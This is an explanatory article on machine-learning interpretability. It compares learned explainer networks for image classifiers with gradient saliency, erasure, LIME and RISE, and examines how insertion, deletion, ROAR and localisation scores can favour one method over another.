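# Learned explainer models compared with gradient saliency, erasure and LIME

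## What is being compared, and how explanations are scored

A trained machine-learning model takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the label "sheep", without giving a reason. Since about 2010, researchers have been developing methods that supply a reason for a single output after the fact. Most of these methods produce an *attribution*, which is a set of scores, one for each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table). A high score means that the feature mattered a lot to that prediction. The *target model*, written $f$ in the formulas, is the trained model whose predictions need explaining.

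The older methods start from scratch with every input. Gradient saliency takes a derivative of the output, erasure deletes pieces of the input and records the change, and LIME fits a small linear model to the target model's answers on altered copies of the input. A *learned explainer* is a second model, trained once on many inputs, that can then explain any new input in a single pass. Whether it explains better than gradient saliency or erasure, or only faster, depends on how the explanations are scored, and the scoring methods have problems.

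The methods can disagree even on simple cases. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, ran four explanation methods on a neural network's prediction, from a handful of medical measurements, that one patient had diabetes. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values (a rule from game theory for dividing credit), gave body-mass index a negative score, as evidence against diabetes. Integrated gradients gave it a positive score.

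### Gradients

The simplest attribution is the derivative of the output with respect to each feature:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For an image classifier, this means the derivative of one class's score with respect to each pixel. A large value means that a tiny change in the pixel would move the score a lot. The values can be plotted as an image called a saliency map, hence the name *gradient saliency*. The method takes little compute because one backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all features at once.

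*Gradient × input* multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value, $a_i = x_i \, \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) identifies this product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the feature went to zero. As Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the method therefore uses zero as its reference point, whether or not zero sensibly represents the absence of a feature in the data. The estimate also assumes that the local slope stays constant, so it is inaccurate where the function bends. They give the example of a unit that outputs zero until its input passes 10 and then rises one for one. The input's score jumps from zero just below 10 to about 10 just above it, although the output is still close to zero.

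Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed *integrated gradients* as a repair. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input on which the prediction is neutral (a black image, say, or an all-zero word vector), and the method adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

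In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line replaces the integral. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and his co-authors call completeness, so each score can be read as a share of the total change from baseline to input. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still defines the method with a straight line, and notes that attributions along any other path between the two points are also complete but might not be symmetric (that is, they might give unequal scores to features with interchangeable roles).

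Two other gradient methods are common baselines. *Guided backpropagation* discards negative signals at each rectified linear unit (the network's standard on-off element) during the backward pass. *SmoothGrad* adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients, on the theory that the gradient varies too sharply between nearby points for its value at any one of them to mean much.

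### Erasure and the removal rule

*Erasure* takes the word "mattered" more literally. Remove a feature, run the target model again, and record the drop:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$. On images, erasure usually removes patches of pixels and is usually called *occlusion*. It requires a separate run of the target model for each feature or patch, so on large inputs it is much slower than computing a gradient.

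An ordinary network cannot process an input with missing pixels, so a removed pixel must be replaced with some value. The *removal rule* determines that value. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) sorted 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which aspect of the model's behaviour they examine, and how they summarise the results. They found that occlusion replaces features with zeros, while LIME uses default values for images and random draws for tables. Some methods that search for an important region of an image blur everything else. Several learned explainers avoid fixed replacement values. L2X and REAL-X pass the remaining features to a surrogate, a stand-in model trained to work from partial inputs, while INVASE uses a model that was itself trained with missing features.

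Covert and his co-authors argue that the only removal rule consistent with the axioms of probability is to average the model's output over the values the removed features would plausibly take given the features that remain. That rule requires a good model of the data, which is why most studies instead replace the removed features with zeros or blur them. Two methods may disagree only because they use different removal rules.

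### LIME

Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented LIME as a way to explain any classifier by learning a simple model around one prediction. The method makes perturbed copies of the input, collects the target model's outputs on them, and fits the simple model, usually a linear one, to those outputs. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, write the fit as

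$$\arg\min_{g \in G}\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{a \in S} \pi(x,a)\,\big[f(a) - g(a)\big]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $S$ is the set of perturbed copies, $g$ is a candidate simple model from the class $G$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity, such as the number of nonzero coefficients. The weight $\pi$ gives copies close to the original more influence. When $g$ is linear its coefficients are the attribution. For photographs LIME first cuts the image into patches of similar pixels and switches whole patches on and off, so its maps can be no finer than the patches.

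LIME and the gradient methods are related. Agarwal et al. proved that a simplified LIME for continuous inputs, with normally distributed noise and no weights or penalty, has the same expected result as SmoothGrad with the same noise. The two differ when the number of samples is finite, and SmoothGrad needed fewer samples to converge in their experiments.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) also needs only the target model's inputs and outputs, but it does not fit a linear model. It covers the image with thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the model's average output over the masks that leave that pixel visible.

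### Learned explainers and their training goals

All the methods so far take one input, do some work, and return one explanation. A learned explainer is a function $E_\phi$ with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and the work goes into choosing those parameters over a whole dataset $D$:

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,\ell\big(E_\phi(x);\, x, f\big)\big]$$

The loss $\ell$ expresses the *training goal*, which is what the explanation has to achieve. After training, the explainer runs on new inputs without further optimization. It is also called an *amortized explainer* because the computation used in training is spread over all later uses.

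*Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares a learned explainer called CoRTX with a version of SHAP that computes each person's explanation from scratch. On a census table with 13 columns, SHAP took about one second per explanation and CoRTX took 0.00015 seconds. Measured against exact Shapley values, the error was 0.0021 for SHAP and 0.007 for CoRTX. CoRTX was therefore several thousand times faster on this task, with about three times the error. Chuang and her co-authors attribute the lower accuracy to training, which fits the explainer to explanations in general rather than to each one individually.

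Speed is only part of the attraction, because $\ell$ can be almost anything that a computer can score, and researchers have tried a wide range of goals:

- A masking model for an image classifier learns to outline a small region that is enough for the classifier's decision and whose removal destroys it.
- A *selector* learns to pick a few features from which a predictor can recover the target model's output, a goal it can also reach by *encoding*, where the choice of features carries the answer and their values become unnecessary.
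- FastSHAP learns to output Shapley values.
- An explainer for a text classifier learns which words matter, in place of a fresh search through possible deletions for every sentence.
- An explainer paired with a student learns to produce explanations that help a second model imitate the target model.
- Some explainers learn to optimise insertion and deletion, the two scores that researchers commonly use to grade image explanations.
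- For time series and graphs, an explainer learns a mask over time steps or connections that leaves the prediction intact.
- A language model can learn to answer questions, in words, about how another model behaves.

A gradient is the slope of the model's function and is not trained to meet any objective, so comparing it with a learned explainer on the explainer's own training objective favors the explainer.

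### One function, several explanations

Shrikumar and her co-authors drew a tiny network on which gradients and erasure fail together. It computes the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

The output $f$ equals the sum of the two features until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. At the input $(1, 1)$, $f = 1$. Setting a feature to zero represents removing it, so the baseline is $(0, 0)$, where $f = 0$.

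Around $(1,1)$ the sum is about 2, well inside the flat part, so both derivatives are zero, and they stay zero when multiplied by the input. Erasing either feature alone doesn't change the output, since $f(0, 1) = f(1, 0) = 1$. All three methods therefore give both features a score of zero, although erasing both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients follows the line $(\alpha, \alpha)$ from the baseline. Along this line, $f = \min(1, 2\alpha)$, which rises until $\alpha = 1/2$ and is flat afterwards. The derivative with respect to each feature is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the integral is $1/2$ and each feature scores 0.5. The scores sum to 1, as completeness requires.

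For LIME, take the four possible masks: keep both features, keep one, keep the other, keep neither. The outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0. When all four count equally, the coefficient of the first feature is the average output with it minus the average output without it, $(1 + 1)/2 - (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$, and the second feature gets the same. (The fitted line has an intercept of 0.25 and misses each of the four outputs by 0.25, so it is no great description of $f$.)

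A selector with a budget of one feature and the goal of preserving the output can keep either $x_1$ or $x_2$. Keeping only $x_1$ gives $f(1, 0) = 1$, and keeping only $x_2$ also gives 1. Both choices preserve the output perfectly, so which one the selector makes depends on chance details of training.

| Method | What it computes at (1, 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope at the input | (0, 0) |
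| Gradient × input | slope times feature value | (0, 0) |
| Erasure, one at a time | drop when one feature goes and the other stays | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | share of the rise from baseline to input | (0.5, 0.5) |
| LIME, four equal masks | average difference the feature makes across masks | (0.5, 0.5) |
| RISE, same four masks | average output while the feature stays | (1, 1) |
| Selector, one feature | a single feature that preserves the output | $x_1$ or $x_2$ |

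All of these results are calculated correctly. A gradient of zero means that a small change to the feature will not affect the output, and an erasure score of zero means that removing that feature alone will not affect it either. Integrated gradients looks more useful for finding which features produced the output, and the selector looks more useful for finding the shortest sufficient reason.

Where two rows of the table agree, the agreement is partly a coincidence of the function and input chosen. At $(0.6, 0.6)$ the sum is 1.2 and the gradient is still zero, but erasing one feature now lowers the output from 1 to 0.6, so erasure gives each feature 0.4. Integrated gradients and LIME give different results on another function that Sundararajan and his co-authors discuss, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$. Only the smaller feature has a nonzero slope along the line from zero, so integrated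 gradients gives $(1, 0)$. LIME on four equally weighted masks gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, as Shapley values do, and erasure gives $(1, 1)$ because removing either feature lowers the output to zero. Sundararajan and his co-authors call a preference between $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what experiment would settle it.

Settings matter as much as the method. In the earlier example of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, halving a mask's weight for every feature it removes, a mild version of LIME's preference for nearby copies, lowers the two LIME coefficients from 0.5 to one third. If removed features are replaced by 0.5 instead of 0, every mask gives an output of 1, so LIME and integrated gradients both return zeros. SmoothGrad gives practically zero when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and about 0.24 when it has a standard deviation of 1. Reporting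 that a learned explainer "disagrees with LIME" therefore says very little without the weights and the removal rule.

### Insertion, deletion and their relatives

Researchers want to measure *faithfulness*, which is how well an explanation reflects what the target model relied on. They can't check this directly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) observe in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew what was important to the model, we would not need to estimate it. Researchers therefore use substitute measures or none at all. Rawal and colleagues cite a count of roughly 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods, of which one in three offered only anecdotal evidence and one in seven ran a user study.

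For images, the most common substitutes are the *deletion* and *insertion* scores, which Petsiuk and his co-authors introduced with RISE. To compute the deletion score, one removes pixels in order of attributed importance, most important first, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A good explanation makes the probability drop early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For the insertion score, one adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred image, and a larger area is better.

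Both scores need a rule for removing pixels, and the original paper uses a different one for each. For insertion it starts from a blurred image, because pixels added to a plain canvas can create false evidence (an oval patch on a plain background may look like a balloon). For deletion it paints removed pixels a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that deletion starts near a real image and insertion starts far from one, and that spread-out attribution maps tend to do well on insertion and sharp maps on deletion. In its experiments, RISE did best on insertion and the paper's own method did best on deletion. If a study reports only one of the two scores, that choice may therefore determine which method ranks first.

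Both scores also depend only on how an attribution orders the features. In the two-feature example, removing either feature first leaves the output at 1 and removing the other takes it to 0, so the deletion area is 0.75 in both orders (with the points joined by straight lines). The attributions $(0, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ therefore score the same.

When the explanation is a set of features $S$, as it is for a selector, a related pair of measures is used, mainly for text. *Sufficiency* measures how much of the output remains when only the selected features are kept, usually as the gap $f(x) - f(x_S)$, where a small gap is good. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much of the output is lost when the selected features are removed, $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})$, where a large gap is good. The two measures can disagree. A selector that returns $x_1$ in the example has perfect sufficiency, since $f(1,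 0) = 1$, but the worst possible comprehensiveness, since $f(0, 1) = 1$ too. Redundant evidence generally causes this disagreement, and it is common in real text. For example, a film review with two damning adjectives still reads as negative when either one is removed.

### Prediction, human agreement and randomised weights

*Simulatability* measures how much an explanation helps its recipient predict the target model's outputs. A person or a student model studies some of the target model's inputs with explanations, then tries to predict its outputs on other inputs. The score is the improvement over a control group that gets no explanations. Rawal and colleagues cite several user studies to support this idea, arguing that explanations help people in practice mainly by letting them anticipate what a model will do. Their own measure, AXE, automates a version of this test. It checks how well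 the features that an explanation ranks highest can, on their own, predict the target model's output across real data points. AXE doesn't mask or perturb anything, so it needs no removal rule.

An explanation can still score well on this kind of measure if it contains the target model's answer, because the student can copy the answer without learning how the model works. Studies that use students therefore usually withhold explanations when scoring the students' predictions.

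*Plausibility* is how closely an explanation matches the one a person would give. For images, researchers often measure it with the pointing game, where the score is the share of images in which the explanation's highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Plausibility is easy to confuse with faithfulness. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises a car partly from the road beneath it. An explanation that highlights the road is then correct but scores worse in the pointing game. Rawal and colleagues add that a human annotation is fixed for each image, so a measure based on it scores an explanation the same way whichever model the explanation came from. If one classifier relies on cows and another on grass, both would need the same explanation to get a perfect score. A high plausibility score is therefore no evidence about what the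 target model did, though it can be useful for other purposes, such as checking whether a display makes sense to doctors.

A check that takes less computation can catch some explanations that have little to do with the model. It replaces the target model's trained weights with random ones and computes the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot have depended much on anything the model learned. Hooker and colleagues describe this as one of a set of sanity checks devised by Adebayo and colleagues, another of which scrambles the training labels. Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can change completely with the weights and still be wrong both times.

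The randomisation check takes more care with a learned explainer. Many learned explainers receive only the input $x$ and have no access to the target model after training, so randomising the target model's weights does not change their output. Checking them properly requires training a second explainer from scratch on the randomised model and comparing the two, which takes far more compute than recomputing a gradient.

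### Masked inputs and retraining

Deletion, insertion, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all run the target model on inputs with parts removed. The model was trained on whole photographs and sentences, so its output on a photograph with half the pixels painted grey may be close to arbitrary. If the output drops, the missing pixels may have carried the evidence, or the picture may have become so unlike the training data that the model fails for reasons unconnected with those pixels. Sundararajan and his co-authors raised this problem in 2017. They turned to axioms because every experiment they could think of mixed up the effects of unusual inputs, a misbehaving model and a bad attribution method.

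Hooker and colleagues tried to fix the experiment with ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a benchmark presented at NeurIPS in 2019. For each attribution method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top fraction with the average colour, and trained a new network from random initial weights on the altered images. Because the new network saw replaced pixels throughout training, their unfamiliarity can't explain low test accuracy. If accuracy is still low, the removed pixels held information that nothing else in the image could replace. The retraining takes a lot of computation, since the benchmark covered 18 ways of estimating importance on three image datasets, with five training runs for each setting.

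A control experiment showed how much the retraining matters. An ordinary ResNet-50 network reached 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, accuracy was 0.5% without retraining and 63.53% with retraining on images damaged in the same way. Most of the original drop came from unfamiliar inputs, since a random tenth of the pixels is enough to classify most photographs.

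ROAR's best-known finding is that plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of pixels, on all three datasets and at every fraction removed from 10% to 90%. They also did no better than an edge detector, which does not use the network at all. The same methods had seemed to work well when the network was not retrained. Classic SmoothGrad did not help, despite its extra computation, but two close variants beat the random ranking by a wide margin. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. Squaring a single gradient, without averaging, did slightly better than random.

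The evidence as of 2019 made gradient saliency look like a weak baseline. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found something similar on the small images of CIFAR-10.

 In that study a retrained network kept its full accuracy until 70% of the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest were gone.

One limitation of ROAR, which the ROAR paper acknowledges, is that the retrained network is a different model from the one being explained and can use any evidence that remains. If two features carry the same information, removing one does not lower the retrained network's accuracy, even if the original model relied on it heavily.

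Retraining measures what information the data contain, which can differ from what a particular model uses. Hooker and colleagues' own toy experiment shows the difference. They generated data with 16 features, of which 4 carried information about the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, uninformative ones first. When features were removed in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it held until 75% of the features had gone and the informative ones began to disappear. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR. But all 16 features share a common source of noise, and a linear model fitted to such data will generally use the 12 uninformative features to cancel that noise out of the other 4. The original model did rely on those 12 features, so its accuracy fell when they were removed.

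*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; latest version from a 2026 workshop) raises a later, stronger objection. The paper tested the effect of blurring finished attribution maps, which cannot add information about the model because the blur has no access to it. Blurring still improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets. It also helped in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant of ROAR meant to remove such distortions.

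The cause appears to be the shape of the holes, since scattered missing pixels are easier to fill in from their neighbours than a solid missing block. On a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random, without using the model to choose the pixels, and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed one rectangle. Song and colleagues still recommend ROAR, with a measure of each map's smoothness reported alongside the score.

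Gradients may therefore have scored poorly in 2019 partly because their maps are speckled, though the blurring experiments don't show how much this mattered. The same bias would favour a learned explainer that produces smooth, compact masks, regardless of what it had learned about the target model.

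## Masking models for image classifiers

One way to explain an image classifier's decision is to search for a mask, a grid of values between 0 and 1 that keeps the pixels the decision depends on and hides the rest. This search usually takes more than 100 optimisation steps per image. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) trained a network to output the mask in a single forward pass. The network handles over a hundred images a second on a standard graphics card.

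Dabkowski and Gal start from two definitions of what a mask should find. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that allows a confident classification on its own. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. In a photograph of several seals, the classifier was still over 90% confident when shown a sufficient region that was little more than part of one whiskered face. The destroying region was much larger because it had to include the evidence of every seal. They wanted one mask that does well by both definitions.

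### The loss

For an image $X$, a class $c$ and a mask $M$, the masking network minimises

$$L(M) = \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(M) + \lambda_2 \mathrm{AV}(M) - \log f_c\big(\Phi(X, M)\big) + \lambda_3\, f_c\big(\Phi(X, 1-M)\big)^{\lambda_4}$$

where $f_c$ is the target model's probability for the class and $\Phi(X, M)$ is the image with everything outside the mask replaced.

- $\mathrm{TV}(M)$, the total variation, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values and so penalises ragged masks.
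- $\mathrm{AV}(M)$ is the average mask value and penalises large masks.
- The logarithm penalises a mask if the classifier can't recognise the class from the masked-in region alone.
- The last term uses the inverted mask, and penalises any probability that survives once the region is gone.

For ImageNet, the four hyperparameters were 10, 0.001, 5 and 0.3. The last is an exponent that increases the penalty when the classifier still gives the class a small probability after removal. At a probability of 1%, the penalty is about 1.26, compared with 0.05 without the exponent.

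The smoothness term discourages masks that destroy the class score without explaining the classifier's decision. Dabkowski and Gal show one whose changes are too faint for a person to notice but stop the classifier from recognising a tabby cat. At the same time, Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi developed a per-image method that optimises nearly the same loss, without the logarithm term. It needs a heavy smoothness penalty to avoid such artefacts, which makes its masks blurry. Dabkowski and Gal argue that a trained network is less likely to produce these artefacts because the network itself acts as a kind of regulariser, making some mask patterns more likely than others.

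### Removal rules and network design

The replacement operation blends the photograph with an alternative image $A$:

$$\Phi(X, M) = X \odot M + A \odot (1 - M)$$

Any fixed replacement image $A$ can add misleading evidence or fail to remove evidence from the original. A patch of solid green may look like grass and raise the probability of "giraffe", while a blurred seashore or mountain range is still recognisable. A masking network can also adapt to whichever replacement rule is used in training, so Dabkowski and Gal draw a new $A$ each time. In half of the cases it is a strongly blurred copy of the photograph, and in the rest it is a random colour with added noise. They report that this greatly improved the masks, but give no figures for the difference.

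The network is a U-Net, in which an encoder shrinks the image into coarse feature maps and a decoder builds the output back up, using the encoder's maps at each scale. The encoder is a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify ImageNet images, and its weights stay frozen. The user also supplies a class. At each location of the coarsest map, the network compares the features with a learned vector for that class and scales them down if they don't match.

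In early training runs, the network ignored the requested class and outlined the most prominent object. The fix was to request a false class 30% of the time and apply only the area penalty in those cases, which made an empty mask the correct output.

### Results against gradients and per-image masks

Dabkowski and Gal trained a masking model for each of three classifiers, on 250,000 images. Their main test was object localisation. They kept the pixels with a mask value above 0.5, drew the tightest box around them, and counted a success if the area shared with a human-drawn box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

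They also proposed a saliency measure. It crops the image to the box, stretches the crop to full size, and runs the classifier on it. If the crop covers a fraction $a$ of the image and the class gets probability $p$, the score is

$$s(a, p) = \log\big(\max(a, 0.05)\big) - \log(p)$$

and lower is better. A crop of a quarter of the image that gets a probability of 0.5 scores $-0.69$. These are the results for GoogLeNet:

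| Method | Localisation error (%) | Saliency measure |
|---|---|---|
| Human-drawn boxes | 0 | 0.284 |
| Masking model | 36.9 | 0.318 |
| Excitation backprop (another backward-pass method) | 39.0 | 0.415 |
| Gradient | 41.7 | 0.451 |
| Guided backpropagation | 42.0 | not reported |
| Per-image mask | 43.1 | not reported |
| Central box, half the image | 46.3 | 0.645 |
| Whole image | 59.7 | 1.366 |

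The masking model performed best on both measures. Its localisation error was about five points lower than the gradient's and about six points lower than the per-image search's. The comparison did not include LIME or occlusion.

The comparison favored the masking model overall. The baseline error rates came from Fong and Vedaldi, who had tried several ways of thresholding each map, which helps the baselines a little. But the masking model used a ResNet-50 to process each image, a stronger network than the GoogLeNet it was explaining, while the gradient method used only GoogLeNet. The masking models for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 had almost the same error, 36.9% and 36.7%. Dabkowski and Gal attributed this to the similarity of the masks, but the masks may have been similar because the masking models shared an encoder. The target model did make some difference, since the error for AlexNet was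 39.8%.

The saliency measure gives better scores to small regions with a high class probability, which is close to the masking model's training objective. A central box chosen without using the image or the classifier closes more than two thirds of the gap between the whole-image score and the masking model's score.

### Localisation as a measure

Localisation, like the pointing game, tests plausibility, so a correct explanation can fail it. Dabkowski and Gal open with the example of a classifier that identifies polar bears by the snow around them. In the conference version of the paper, they concede that saliency "is not equivalent to localisation", explaining that a classifier usually needs only a dog's head, while the human-drawn box includes the legs and tail. They still consider localisation useful because the two regions overlap heavily.

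That holds only if the classifier uses the object. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) explicitly assumes that a well-trained model would base its predictions on features of the object itself. But users often want an explanation to show whether a model does this. A conference reviewer of *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* raised this objection, and added that it was unclear whether the maps showed the saliency of the classifier or of the masking network.

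Evidence from brain scans also shows that localization can improve without a consistent gain in faithfulness. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) studies Grad-CAM, a method that builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer's activations, weighted by gradients. It compares a tumour classifier trained normally with one trained with an extra loss that keeps its heatmaps consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The extra loss raised the pointing-game score, measured against tumour outlines, from 27.24% to 36.02%. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 and a third removal test stayed at 0.57.

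The study is small, with one dataset and one random seed, and the extra loss changed the classifier as well as its heatmaps. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) also found, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, that removal scores like these can be statistically unreliable and rank methods inconsistently. Still, better localisation did not generally improve the scores.

### Which ingredients matter

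By 2020 there were many variants of the masking idea, each with its own additions. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tested them one design choice at a time on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 classifier and 50,000 held-out images. At each stage they kept the variant with the lowest localisation error, so they judged variants by how accurately they located objects.

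Three choices helped. The first was to train on the masked-in and masked-out images together, as Dabkowski and Gal had done. For the masked-out image, making the classifier's output as uncertain as possible worked better than lowering the probability of the correct class (35.7% error against 38.0% with a fixed classifier). The second was to feed the masker the classifier's late layers. One version had an error of 71.9% with only the earliest of five blocks and 33.2% with only the last two, which was slightly better than with all five. The third was to keep training the classifier alongside the masker.

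Filling the masked regions with realistic content from a generative network did not lower the localisation error, and neither did forcing the mask to be strictly on or off. The results also cast doubt on Dabkowski and Gal's saliency measure, where lower is better, because on the held-out images a fixed central box scored $-0.09$, while a masker trained on both objectives against a fixed classifier scored 0.07.

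The masker needed very little training data. With ten images from each of the 1,000 classes, its localisation error was 38.5%, compared with 35.8% for the fully trained model. Using the whole training set for the same small number of steps improved on the ten-image result by only 0.7 points. Training on 125 images from each of 100 classes gave a worse result despite the larger total, so the number of classes mattered more than the number of images. The masker is only a two-layer convolutional network on top of the classifier's features, which evidently already indicate where the object is. Phang and colleagues take the ease of the task as a reason to reconsider the evaluation measures as well as the methods.

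Phang and colleagues trained only masking models in these experiments, and said they left out gradient methods because those had done poorly on sanity checks. Their own maps passed the remove-and-retrain test, where accuracy fell steeply as the highest-ranked pixels were removed, and the weight-randomisation test, where the maps changed as more layers were scrambled. The second result is weak evidence, because this masker takes the classifier's activations as input, and scrambling the input would change the output of almost any network.

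### A classifier trained alongside the masker

Phang and colleagues took their version of joint training from *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (Żołna, Geras and Cho, 2018). The classifier keeps learning from both whole and masked images, and the masker trains against a past version of the classifier drawn from a stored pool. A faint pattern that fools one version is unlikely to fool every version in the pool, so the masker has to cover real evidence.

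This changes what the mask explains. Żołna and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every image consists of two identical copies side by side. One classifier might use only the left copy and another only the right, with equal accuracy. A faithful mask for either would cover only the half that classifier uses, but their method aims to cover both halves because it looks for everything that any classifier could use. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the approach "may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier". The co-trained version gave their lowest localisation errors, so the best-performing method in their comparison does not strictly explain the original model.

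In Żołna and colleagues' experiments, the localisation error was 53.5% when the masker trained against the original classifier alone. It fell to 41.3% when the pool of classifiers held the original and the newest version, 36.5% with only the newest, and 36.1% in their best setting. The fixed-classifier version had no smoothness penalty, and its masks looked adversarial, since filling the holes from the surrounding pixels restored much of the accuracy. Dabkowski and Gal, with more safeguards, had reached 36.9% against a fixed classifier, so the 53.5% error does not show that faithful masks must localise badly.

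Another experiment by Żołna and colleagues is harder to reconcile with using localisation to test explanations. They left 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes out of training for both the classifier and the masker. The localisation error was between 37.9% and 40.0% on the three groups of missing classes, and between 37.4% and 38.0% on the groups that were present. The masker found objects from the missing classes almost as well, even though the classifier had no label for them and so made no correct decision to explain.

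### One mask per class: Explainer and Explanandum

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, returned to a frozen classifier, which they call the Explanandum. Their Explainer outputs a separate mask for every class in one pass. During training, they merged the masks of the classes present in the picture into a single target mask. The loss is low when the classifier recognises those classes from the target region and its output for the rest of the picture is uncertain. Further terms keep the masks smooth and small, with lower and upper limits on area that allow for objects of different sizes. They trained the Explainer from random weights so that it could not use knowledge of object outlines from earlier training.

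To test whether the masks were specific to a class, they masked photographs with the mask for the right class or for a wrong one and recorded the classifier's confidence. For photographs containing cats, the mean probability of "cat" was 72.8% with no mask. The masks changed it as follows:

| Source of the mask | With the cat mask (%) | With the dog mask (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 60.6 | 6.3 |
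| Grad-CAM | 43.7 | 9.0 |
| RISE | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Loss of Dabkowski and Gal, in the new network | 72.6 | 59.2 |

The Explainer's masks keep most of the evidence for the right class and almost none for the wrong one. However, the test closely matches the Explainer's training goal, and Grad-CAM has no such goal. Stalder and colleagues also average over nine thresholds, which suits nearly binary masks because the higher thresholds shrink a soft heatmap. The last row is an adaptation of Dabkowski and Gal's method, because their network did not fit classifiers that allow several labels per image. The adaptation keeps their loss but drops the class selector.

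The extremal perturbations method searches each image for the region of a given size that most affects the class score, which took too long for this test. Apart from example pictures, the method appears only in a comparison with human-drawn object outlines. On the VOC-2007 photographs with a VGG-16 classifier, the Explainer labelled 74.6% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.5% for Grad-CAM and 63.9% for extremal perturbations. An empty mask scored 66.3% because most of each picture is background. On the COCO-2014 photographs with a ResNet-50, the Explainer scored 65.3%, below both Grad-CAM (67.3%) and the empty mask (70.4%).

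Outlines have the same weakness as boxes, and Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that an attribution need not cover the whole object. Their photographs of trains are more informative than the scores. The Explainer and the other methods all highlight the tracks as well, which suggests that the classifier had learned to use them. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) has since applied the design to text, adapting the masking step because a word cannot simply be dimmed like a pixel.

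### Fine-tuning on each image: LTX

*Learning to Explain* (Barkan, Asher and colleagues, 2023) introduced LTX, whose explainer starts as a copy of the target model with a new output layer that produces a mask. LTX first trains the explainer on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. Then, instead of producing each mask in a single pass, it fine-tunes the explainer separately on each photograph it explains, for up to 25 steps. The loss has only two parts, one favoring masks that preserve the original prediction and the other favoring small masks. LTX replaces hidden pixels with a constant value that it learns along with the explainer.

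The main test works like the deletion score, but it tracks whether the model's top class stays the same instead of how probable that class is. When the least important pixels are removed first, a larger area under the curve is better. On a vision transformer, LTX scored 64.8 and the best baseline, an attention-based method, scored 54.6. When the most important pixels are removed first, a smaller area is better, and LTX scored 11.2 while the best baseline scored 17.0.

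Barkan and colleagues used these two scores to choose which version of the explainer to keep, both in the first stage and during fine-tuning on each test image. If fine-tuning did not improve the score, they went back to the earlier map. LTX could therefore use the best-scoring of many maps for each image, while each baseline produced only one. Its advantage was smaller on scores not used directly for this selection. For the transformer, LTX led by 5.4 points on insertion and 3.1 on deletion. For a ResNet-101, it was slightly behind Grad-CAM on insertion (50.5 against 51.5) but ahead on deletion. Two other explainers, AHA and Ra-NEM, train on the insertion and deletion scores themselves.

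The baselines were mostly attention methods and relatives of Grad-CAM, and didn't include LIME, RISE or integrated gradients. The results tables include only the fine-tuned explainer, so readers can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the initial training and how much from the per-image search.

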